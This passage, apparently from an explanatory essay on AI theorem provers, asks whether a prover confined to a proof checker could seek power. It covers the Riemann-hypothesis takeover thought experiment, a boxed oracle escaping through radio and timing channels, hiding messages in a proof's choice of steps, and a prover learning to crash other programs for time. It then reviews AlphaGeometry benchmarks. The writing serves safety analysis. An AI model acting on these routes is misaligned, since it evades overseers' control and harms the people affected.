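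The prover can also see everything that determines what its next tactic will do, because each proof state contains all the relevant facts and goals. A doctor, by contrast, sees symptoms, has to infer the disease, and may order a test purely to find out more. A proof state doesn't show whether it is a dead end, as `exfalso` illustrates, but finding out is a matter of working out consequences, whereas the doctor may be missing a fact that can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

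A chess player has to consider how the opponent will reply, and a company that cuts its prices has to consider whether its rivals will cut theirs. A theorem doesn't become harder to prove in response to a prover's progress. Inside Lean, a prover therefore gains nothing by working out what anyone believes or wants, although manipulation requires that ability and Yudkowsky's handaxe argument links it to mathematics.

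Lean also defines success completely, since the kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. A city council that wants safer streets has to choose a measure of safety, such as the number of reported accidents, and it could improve that number by making accidents harder to report. A prover can succeed without proving the intended theorem only if the kernel has a bug or someone has stated the theorem incorrectly.

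Lastly, the prover isn't part of the space it searches. Someone planning to cross a mountain range could freeze on the way, so they have to plan for their own survival. The goals and facts that the prover receives don't describe the computer running the search, and no tactic deals with its power supply. The computer can still affect the search, though. Hubert and colleagues had to limit the time each tactic could take and the size of the numbers it could use, to prevent runaway computations. With a time limit, whether a slow tactic succeeds might depend on how busy the computer is.

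These differences show that exploring proof states does not require planning over real-world outcomes. A prover could excel at this without any model of the world. But these are differences between problems, and a system may have abilities that its problem doesn't require. Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. A general-purpose language model has also trained on novels, news and arguments between people, so it knows a great deal about the world before it tries to prove a theorem.

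### Does slow feedback make planning worthwhile?

Some AI safety researchers think that whether training favours models that plan over outcomes generally depends on the gap between an action and the feedback on it. When feedback is quick and easy to get, a learner can develop good habits by trial and error, as a cook learns how much salt to add by tasting the soup. Someone planting an orchard waits years for fruit and can't risk many failures, so it helps to think about soil, frost and prices beforehand. In the strongest version of this argument, planning over outcomes is worthwhile only where feedback is slow, uncertain or hard to get.

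People who argue that slow feedback leads to planning contrast language models with AlphaZero. A language model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, and it mostly imitates. AlphaZero looks ahead, and it gets feedback only when the game ends. This is weak evidence, because AlphaZero's developers built in the lookahead as a tree search. Slow feedback is also clearly not enough by itself, since natural selection gives feedback over whole lifetimes and has still produced countless organisms, such as bacteria, that don't plan.

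When a system is rewarded only for a finished proof, as in *Automated Theorem Proving in Intuitionistic Propositional Logic by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it must take many steps in a long proof before it gets any feedback. Wu and colleagues found that their system could prove a difficult theorem by accident and then need many attempts to prove it again. They had to replay its earlier successful proofs whenever it failed on a theorem it had once proved.

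Sonoda and colleagues show mathematically why length matters. They consider a prover that always takes the step with the highest estimated chance of success. If a bound ε on the error in these estimates holds at every step, and L is the average number of calls to Lean before the prover succeeds or runs out of budget, then, under their assumptions:

best possible success rate − prover's success rate ≤ 2 × L × ε

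With ε at 0.01 and L at 10, the prover comes within 20 percentage points of the best possible rate. With L at 50, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The bound is a worst case, so real provers may do much better, but it shows how small misjudgements can add up over a long proof.

However, the gap in time and money is small. Wu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per attempt and a tenth of a second per tactic, so running the tactics for a failed attempt took at most five seconds. Someone planting an orchard would have much less need to plan for frost if they could test 50 decisions that quickly.

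Developers can also shorten the gap by rewarding partial progress, but this makes the definition of success less exact. Wu and colleagues gave their system 0.2 for closing a subgoal and 0.1 for creating new ones. They deducted 5 for a failed attempt, partly to discourage it from collecting small rewards for progress unrelated to the theorem. AlphaProof's developers instead trained its network only on successful proofs and disproofs, so that it learned to predict the tactic that had worked in each state. The tree search and Lean had already dealt with the delay, so the network's policy could learn by imitation, with feedback on every tactic.

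Provers also have more reason to set intermediate goals when proofs are longer. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes a framework in which the prover proposes its own subgoals, such as lemmas, and is rewarded along the way. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) distinguishes tactics from higher-level actions that choose, order and reuse whole blocks of a proof. Working this way is more like planning than picking one tactic after another is, and it supports Yudkowsky's remark that mathematics is very much about goals. But the subgoals are still mathematical statements. The feedback argument gives a reason to expect better planning over whatever affects the reward, which for a prover confined to Lean is the proof.

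A mathematician who expects to spend a year on a theorem has to plan the year as well as the proof, which may involve applying for a grant, booking computer time and asking a colleague about a lemma. These plans concern real-world outcomes, and feedback on them is slow. A prover that can only send tactics to Lean can do none of this, but an AI agent that can also run programs, send messages and decide how to use its computing budget can do some of it. For such an agent, a long proof could fully meet the condition.

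## Does a proof checker leave any room for seeking power?

An agent that can run programs and send messages has many ways to get money and computers or to keep itself running. A prover that can only send tactics to Lean seems unable to pursue any of these, which would make it an exception to instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual convergent subgoals, including staying alive, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources, information and better cognitive abilities.

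### The argument that it leaves none

The argument that such a prover will not seek power has four premises:

1. The prover chooses only among tactics, and a tactic only changes the proof state.
2. No tactic gains resources for the prover or prevents anyone from shutting it down.
3. Lean judges the output only as valid or invalid, so the prover gains nothing by persuading or deceiving anyone.
4. An agent has reason to pursue a subgoal only if one of its actions could bring the subgoal closer, and only if this would help it reach its final goal.

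If all four are true, the prover never has a reason to pursue resources or its own survival.

More computing time would still be valuable to the prover. In *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical paper on whether most goals call for the same means, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. The prover is an extreme case because it can't even try to get more computing time.

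Proofs in Lean can have subgoals. To prove that √2 is not a fraction, a prover might first show that a whole number is even if its square is even. That lemma is also useful elsewhere. Provers working on very different theorems will need many of the same lemmas, which is one reason Lean users collect them in Mathlib. This is a kind of instrumental convergence, but it is harmless. Using a lemma doesn't take it away from anyone else, so provers don't have to compete for lemmas the way people compete for money, land and electricity.

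### An agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis

A well-known thought experiment about instrumental convergence involves proving a theorem. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, credit it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He imagined an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis that turns the planet, with everyone on it, into computing resources. In a larger version, told by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and described in the short entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computronium, meaning matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity in the process.

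The agent in this story could harm people without any hostility toward them, because more computers make it more likely to find a proof, people are made of matter it could use, and they might switch it off.

The agent in the thought experiment has the same goal as a prover in Lean and could submit its proof to the same kernel. But premise 1 fails, because this agent chooses among actions in the world, such as building a factory, as well as among tactics. Some of those actions gain resources or prevent a shutdown, so premise 2 fails too. The checker doesn't prevent this, since Lean would accept a valid proof even from a computer the size of a planet. The thought experiment works with any theorem hard enough for extra computing power to matter.

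### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A thought experiment depends on its reader's intuitions, so several researchers have looked for a mathematical version. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a 2015 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, built on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems of almost any design would have incentives to acquire computing power and other resources.

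Their model divides a universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions, acts in each one and tries to maximise the regions' total value to it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates their three theorems, which concern a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources the agent put in and sometimes more.

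- If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there.
- If it can also use the proceeds to do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region in some way.
- If it does care about the region, but by at most an amount c, the same holds whenever it would gain more than c elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by ruining a bit set to 1, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score at each step is a count of the 1s, weighted by region.

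Suppose the region where humans live has ten 1s and another region has ten 0s. If the weights are 0 for the human region and 1 for the other, the agent ruins all ten human bits and raises its score per step from 0 to 10. A weight of 0.5 on the human region doesn't save it, because ruining each bit loses 0.5 points but allows a gain of 1 in the other region. With a weight of 2, the agent leaves the human bits alone.

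*Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* states that if some action increases an agent's pool of resources, the agent will take it unless it has a specific incentive not to. A prover in Lean doesn't meet this condition, because none of its actions returns more resources than it uses.

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process without specifying the reward function, and ask what the best policy would be for most reward functions. They define "most" by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative.

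For example, suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can either shut down or settle in one of three rooms. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent avoids it in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues prove two general results of this kind. First, an action tends to be optimal when it offers everything that another action offers, up to a relabelling of the states, and more, provided that the agent can't reach the same states by another route. Second, agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run tend not to end up in any particular terminal state, a state they can never leave. Since models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, such agents tend to avoid it.

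They also define the power an agent has in a state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The average is over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

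One example is Pac-Man, which a commenter on the 2021 debate had used as a case of a harmless goal. If a ghost catches the player, only the "game over" screen remains, while a living player can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Most rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score. This doesn't make Pac-Man dangerous, because the only thing the player can protect is its life in the maze.

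### A proof tree with one extra action

The shuffling result also applies to proof trees. A finished proof is a terminal state because no goals remain. Suppose one tactic finishes a proof immediately, while another leads to a choice of three unfinished states where the prover could stop for good. If one of these four final states gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, then, strangely, three of the four ways to place the 1 favour the tactic that doesn't finish the proof.

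For most rewards, the best policy would avoid finishing the proof. But the developers chose the fourth reward, which makes the prover go directly to a finished proof, a state that formally resembles shutdown. Power in this tree means only having many unfinished proofs to choose from.

The earlier proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" takes five calls to Lean, so a prover with a budget of four can't finish it. If we add an action called `more_time`, which uses one call and provides ten more, the prover can take that action and finish the proof with the 13 calls it then has. The table shows what happens with the same budget and theorems of different lengths.

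| Calls in the shortest proof | Can the prover succeed without `more_time`? | Requests it needs to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | No | 1 |
| 13 | No | 1 |
| 1,000 | No | 111 |

The same action now helps with nearly every theorem that isn't very short, which is what instrumental convergence means. This involves no shuffling, since the prover's own reward favours the request. If each call lowers that reward, as each tactic did in AlphaProof, the prover should ask only when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Without such a penalty, asking for more doesn't reduce the prover's chances when the length of the proof is unknown.

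Premises 1 and 2 both fail now, because `more_time` changes the prover's budget instead of the proof state, and a larger budget is a resource. The kernel works as before. The prover was harmless because it had a short list of actions, and the proof checker contributed little to that.

`more_time` can also be harmless if it sends a request to a scheduling program that enforces a fixed limit. Letting the prover run any command on its computer would be a much bigger change, because it might then stop other people's jobs or copy itself to another machine. The Riemann agent is the extreme case, because its available actions extend to the whole physical world.

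### Do the theorems predict what an agent will do?

Thorstad argues that these theorems establish less than people want from them. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third would support fears of a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A prover that requests ten more calls to Lean is pursuing a resource, but this falls far short of disempowering humanity.

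Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to the shuffling of rewards. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If someone swapped the values he puts on the two outcomes, he would rob her, but this doesn't mean he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more shuffles that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. The proof tree supports him, since three of the four possible rewards favour not finishing and the real prover finishes anyway. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

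In Thorstad's other example, "Dreamland", the designers replace the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most rewards would now favour going to Dreamland. One could answer that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally and treat them as a single state, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

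These objections seem strong against counting rewards, but they don't affect the `more_time` example, which used one known reward. That prover would also gain nothing by going to Dreamland, since there are no accepted proofs there. When people know an agent's goal and available actions, they can check directly whether taking resources would help, and for a long proof it would.

Thorstad objects that designers choose the weights in the toy universe, so they could give the human region a large one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had a partial answer. They argued that the agent still wouldn't leave humans alone, but would push their region to an extreme that probably wouldn't satisfy people's complicated preferences. Thorstad replies that this may be true but the theorems don't prove it.

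Gallow tests instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are random. He proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. But he also finds that the agent leans towards options with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires in many situations, and towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and the agent is equally likely to want each one, it waits on the first day nine times out of ten.

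An agent can prefer having more choices even when that puts its survival at risk. In Gallow's example, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes from results like this that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

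The Riemann agent's desires aren't random, though. Somebody gave it a goal that more computing power would help it achieve, and Gallow thinks it reasonable to expect that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. His point that gathering power can get in the way of a goal still applies to such an agent. If an AI wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Similarly, an agent that can soon prove its theorem with the computers it has gains little by first taking over the solar system. It has more reason to seek power if the proof is out of reach with those computers and taking others would be easy and likely to work.

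### An oracle that answers with one bit

If the danger depends on which actions an AI can take, someone could try to remove actions until nothing dangerous is left. In Yudkowsky's dialogue about this idea, Alice keeps restricting an AI and Bob keeps finding ways around the restrictions.

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob points out that this depends on giving it the goal of only answering questions, which is hard to define. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he suggests that it could use the currents in its own transistors to affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. She then runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans, but Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code. When she limits its answer to a few bits, he objects that the timing of the answer also carries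 information, and that even a choice between two policies could steer the future towards another hostile AI.

Bob agrees that Alice's last design might actually work. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics. The proof goes only to a verifier, which outputs 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it.

A proof checker might prevent power seeking because it leaves the AI almost nothing to choose. If the theorem has no proof, nothing the AI does can make the checker output a 1, assuming the checker has no bugs. If a proof exists, the AI can decide only whether to supply it. It can't use its wording to persuade anyone, because nobody will read what it wrote.

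Bob then says the system is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the system could take mathematics beyond what humans would achieve in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but says AI alignment research would be only a week or a month ahead, because most of that work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them.

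"Useless" here means useless for preventing an AI catastrophe; a prover could still be useful to a number theorist. Bob's objection is similar to the one Yudkowsky's readers met in 2022 when they asked whether a prover could solve alignment, which was that nobody could state the theorem. Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems as well. Bob rejects this because the AI could then influence how people design future AIs, and it might slip something dangerous into its suggestions.

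### Using proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Other people have tried to get more out of such a box without giving the AI more freedom. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* starts with the problem that a one-bit answer shows that a proof exists but doesn't reveal it. Releasing the proof would be risky because a theorem usually has many proofs, and the AI would choose which one people see.

The proposal is to define the answer so tightly that only one is acceptable, such as the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs. The user finds it by asking yes-or-no questions, starting with whether there is a proof shorter than 500,000 characters. Halving the range each time finds the shortest length, up to a million characters, in about 20 questions. The user then asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with a certain string, and recovers the text piece by piece.

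This requires trustworthy "no" answers, which an AI can't support by showing the verifier a proof, as it can with a "yes". The proposal therefore uses interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power asks a much stronger prover questions based on secret random numbers. A simple example is a person who claims they can tell two colas apart. A friend who can't taste the difference tosses a coin to decide which one to pour, hides the result and asks which cola it was. Someone guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 rounds right. With similar methods, a verifier can in principle confirm the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that would take.

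The AI can still refuse to answer. It might answer some questions and not others to guide its users towards a plan. The proposal calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. The AI could also choose when to answer, but the users can prevent this by always waiting a fixed time and treating any later answer as a refusal. Nobody knows how much extra work the exchange would require from the AI.

Such an oracle could design software and chips to a specification, find security holes and break codes. According to the proposal, this would help its owners acquire money and power. So even an AI that cannot seek power itself can give people a lot of it.

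In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using proofs more widely, to show that AI systems and the machines that run them meet requirements set by humans. A powerful AI could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people could trust a small checker instead of the AI. Unlike Alice, they would keep and run the program.

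The guarantee covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out, but many programs still qualify, and the AI could choose one that leaks private data through its running time. For a robot or a power station, the specification also has to describe the physical world, the same obstacle that limited the use of a theorem prover for alignment.

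### Side effects, trained goals and readers

A real prover can fail to match the four premises in several ways. For example, its tactics have effects outside Lean, because running them uses memory, electricity and time. Suppose a prover shares a computer with other programs, and one tactic uses so much memory that it crashes one of them. Later tactics would then run faster and exceed their time limits less often. If this happened regularly, training could reward that tactic, and the prover would accidentally acquire a crude version of `more_time` even though nothing in it represents the other program.

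Lean is also a programming language, so a Lean file can contain commands that read other files or start other programs while Lean processes it. A prover that writes whole files could use these commands unless its developers block them, but one that picks from a fixed list of tactics can't. Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends on how the developers set up the system.

Another problem is that Premise 3 describes what Lean rewards, but the prover may learn to aim at something else. Thorstad distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever functions a system learns to optimise internally. He mentions an agent trained to open chests with keys, which also came to value collecting the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

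Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. This chat answer is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a difficult task.

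Inside Lean, a prover can do little to pursue an unintended goal except choose which proof to give or withhold one. But developers can connect the same network to a command line or a web browser, where it could take different actions and would still have any unintended goals it had learned.

People also read proofs, and a valid proof can carry a hidden message. If a proof has ten places where either of two steps would work, there are 1,024 valid versions, and the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. With 800 such places, a proof could hold a message of 100 characters, at eight bits per character. Lean files can also contain comments in ordinary English, which the kernel ignores. Deleting the comments and renaming the variables would remove the easiest hiding places, but the choice of steps could still carry a message.

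A prover would need to know something about its readers to influence them deliberately through a message hidden in a proof. A tree search trained only on formal mathematics has no such knowledge, but a language model does. A proof can also influence people without a hidden message, because mathematicians borrow its ideas and may spend years developing them. Alice's box prevents both kinds of influence by destroying the proof, but few mathematicians would accept that, since they read proofs to learn why a theorem is true.

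## AlphaGeometry: what the network adds to a deduction engine

In most provers, it is hard to separate the contributions of learned intuition and search. AlphaGeometry, a geometry prover that Google DeepMind published in January 2024, makes this easier because a conventional program does all the deduction and a neural network only suggests points to add to the diagram. Researchers can switch the network off, or replace it with a cruder method, and count how many problems the system still solves.

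### A proof that needs an extra point

Many olympiad geometry problems are hard because the proof needs an auxiliary construction, a point or line that isn't in the problem statement. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the problem of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The deduction engine starts from AB = AC and derives every fact it can. It runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal.
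2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. It now knows that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, since they share AD, so the angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine had stalled again, the model would have proposed another point, and the loop could have continued for up to 16 rounds.

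The engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other writes known facts about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and combines them. For example, it concludes that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because b and d both equal half of a + c. The engine alternates between the two parts until neither produces anything new, which usually takes seconds and at most a few minutes.

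The engine makes every deduction it can, so the difficult choice is which of infinitely many points to add. A useless point wastes time, but everything already proved remains true. Adding a point therefore can't make a provable goal unprovable, as `exfalso` can in Lean.

AlphaGeometry chooses points with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions and drops the rest. The language model makes 32 proposals for each partial solution, and the program keeps the 512 that the model scores highest, without using a separate value network. A full round therefore covers 16,384 proposals.

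### Training without human proofs

Few geometry proofs exist in a form a computer can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and ran the deduction engine on them. Every fact the engine derived was a theorem, and tracing the deductions backwards gave a proof and the conditions that proof needed.

Some of these proofs use points that aren't needed to state the theorem. In one example, the theorem is that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, and the proof also uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw those lines. The program moves D and E from the problem into the proof as constructions, which the language model learns to supply. The program can make as many examples as computing time allows, because it takes these points from finished proofs and avoids the hard problem of guessing which points to add to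 a diagram.

Trinh and colleagues ran 100,000 processors for 72 hours and, after removing duplicates, had 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million involved auxiliary constructions. They pre-trained the model on all 100 million, then fine-tuned it on those 9 million. The model was small, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and it had no other training data.

### What happens without each part

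The main test, IMO-AG-30, consists of 30 geometry problems adapted from olympiads since 2000. AlphaGeometry solved 25, while the best earlier program had solved 10. The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem, so that 4 marks out of 7 count as 0.57.

Trinh and colleagues then ran ablations, which remove or shrink one component of a system to see how much it contributed. The table includes the ablations and some versions that get their constructions from another source.

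| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pre-training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with a beam of 8 instead of 512 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with 2 rounds of search instead of 16 | 21 |
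| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Adding algebra to the engine let it solve seven more problems without a network, and adding the network let it solve another 11. With the network, the engine also solved seven more problems than it did with hand-written heuristics, although Trinh and colleagues ran the heuristics on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computation.

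GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, had read far more mathematics than AlphaGeometry's network, but its constructions helped the deduction engine solve only one more problem. The smaller network had learned what this particular engine needed. Without pre-training, AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems, which supports this explanation because pre-training consisted mostly of proofs with no constructions. By learning to predict the engine's deductions, the network got better at suggesting points the engine could use.

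AlphaGeometry solved only four fewer problems when its beam was 64 times narrower, which suggests that the quality of the network's suggestions matters more than their number. But a difference of four problems out of 30 is small, and the table doesn't include an engine that adds points at random. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 11 extra problems solved with the network needed good suggestions rather than just many of them.

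The network's advantage was much smaller on a larger set of 231 problems, which included textbook exercises and famous theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7 per cent of them, and the engine with hand-written heuristics solved 92.2 per cent.

### Solving geometry by algebra

The previous best score of 10 came from Wu's method, which Wen-Tsün Wu published in 1978. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the others.

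Algebra can prove that the angles at B and C of a triangle are equal when AB = AC, without the midpoint D or any other construction. With B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y), where y > 0, AB = AC means that x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², which simplifies to x = 1. The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(2 − x), and both sides equal y when x = 1. Wu's method does the same kind of elimination systematically, for problems with many more variables.

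In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran the method on the 30 problems. It solved 15, even though they could translate only 26 of the 30 into the software. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. On the problems it failed, the laptop typically ran out of memory within five minutes.

Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, run alongside each other without the network, solved 21 problems, three more than the engine solved with hand-written heuristics and four fewer than AlphaGeometry. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed, so the two together solved 27.

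So a fixed calculation is enough for half of this test, without intuition or a search for constructions. Trinh and colleagues had acknowledged that algebraic methods can in theory decide every problem in the set, but objected that these methods use too much time and memory and don't produce proofs that people can read. The lack of readable proofs matters to a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true, but less to someone using the score as evidence about what hard thinking requires. Siddharth Bhat, one of Sinha's co-authors, compared olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room".

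### Adding points at random

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built an engine similar to AlphaGeometry's but about 20 times faster. It solved 15 of the 30 problems by itself, and 25 when they let it add random points and try again.

They also wrote a set of heuristics called HAGeo, which solved 28 without a neural network. HAGeo gives every point in the diagram numerical coordinates and looks for coincidences that a student might notice in an accurate drawing, such as three lines that pass through one point or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. It picks up to six of these points at random, adds them to the diagram and runs the deduction engine, and it can repeat this thousands of times. The heuristics in Trinh's comparison followed fixed rules for adding a point to a given pattern,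 which may be why they did so much worse.

Duan and colleagues thought the 30 problems were too few and too easy, so they also collected 409 problems that people had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The table shows how many each system solved, with the number of attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points (2,048) | HAGeo (2,048) | Random points (8,192) | HAGeo (8,192) |
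|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

This comparison does not show that AlphaGeometry's network is worse than chance, because the two systems differed in more than how they chose points. The random points were used with a faster engine, and Duan and colleagues had to cut AlphaGeometry's beam from 512 to 16 to run it on one machine within a time limit. Nobody has reported how the network would do with the faster engine.

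The comparison between random points and HAGeo is much cleaner because both use the same engine and the same number of attempts. Raising the number of random attempts from 2,048 to 8,192 solved 14 more problems, while choosing better points with no extra attempts solved 59 more. Intuition about which points to add therefore helped much more than extra attempts, but it didn't have to come from a neural network, since people could write it down as a few rules about coincidences.

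Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of the first problem of the 2020 olympiad. One step assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it, so they count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. The engine itself made the bad deduction, probably because of a programming error, and there was no separate kernel like Lean's to reject it. An olympiad gold medallist checked Duan and colleagues' own proofs by hand.

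Some networks contribute more than AlphaGeometry's did. For their system TongGeometry, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, trained a policy network to suggest constructions and a value network to estimate the number of steps left. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems, or 28 without the value network. On another 225 olympiad problems, its networks raised the score from 101 to 183, while AlphaGeometry's network raised its engine's score from 74 to 102. This second test favours TongGeometry somewhat, because its problems came from the collection whose statistics guided TongGeometry's training data, although the training data included none of them.

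### AlphaGeometry2

DeepMind's next version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad within 30 seconds, which contributed to the company's silver-medal result. Hubert and colleagues say they couldn't use Lean for this problem because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary geometry, including incircles.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, tested AlphaGeometry2 on all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 problems. It solved 42 (84 per cent), while the original AlphaGeometry solved 27 (54 per cent). The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9.

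Much of this rise came from a language that can express more problems, not from better reasoning. The original's language could express only 66 per cent of the problems, about 33 of the 50, so even a perfect search could not have solved more. The new language covers 88 per cent. It can describe moving points, as in "when X moves along this line, Z stays on a fixed circle", and equations that add up several angles or lengths. It still excludes inequalities, solid geometry and problems with an arbitrary number of points. Of the problems each system's language could express, the original solved about 82 per cent and AlphaGeometry2 solved 95 per cent.

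The new engine is also over 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it can't solve alone, it finishes deriving facts in an average of 3.4 seconds instead of nearly 20 minutes. It can now handle two names for the same point. To prove that two lines meet on a circle, for example, the system can define a second point where one of the lines crosses the circle, and then prove that this is the point where the lines meet.

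The language model is now based on Gemini, Google's general model family, and was trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Before it proposes a point, it receives the facts the engine has derived, the further facts the engine could derive if the goal were true, and the facts that appear true from measuring the diagram. Providing the second set resembles means-ends analysis, because it gives the model what lies between the known facts and the goal.

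AlphaGeometry2 also runs several search trees at once. Some are wide and shallow, others are narrow and deep, and they use different language models. When an attempt fails, the program saves any facts it proved about the original problem in a shared database, where the other trees can use them.

Chervonyi and colleagues tested the network's suggestions with and without search. The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems. On 26 problems that need constructions, the same number as the full system solved beyond those 16, the network solved 2 when it gave only its most likely answer, with no tree search. With 32 varied answers per problem, still without tree search, it solved 9. The network's first suggestion was therefore rarely enough, and the system needed search to turn useful suggestions into proofs.

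More search stopped helping fairly soon. With one search tree, the best setting kept 128 partial solutions for four rounds, and neither keeping more of them nor drawing more samples increased the number of problems solved. More training also had limited benefit. With one network, the system solved 27 problems after only 250 training steps, matching the original AlphaGeometry.

Models first trained on general mathematical text did no better than models trained from scratch on geometry. Adding images of the diagrams didn't improve a model used on its own either. But both the pretrained models and those given images generated slightly different points from the other models, which made them useful in the combined system.

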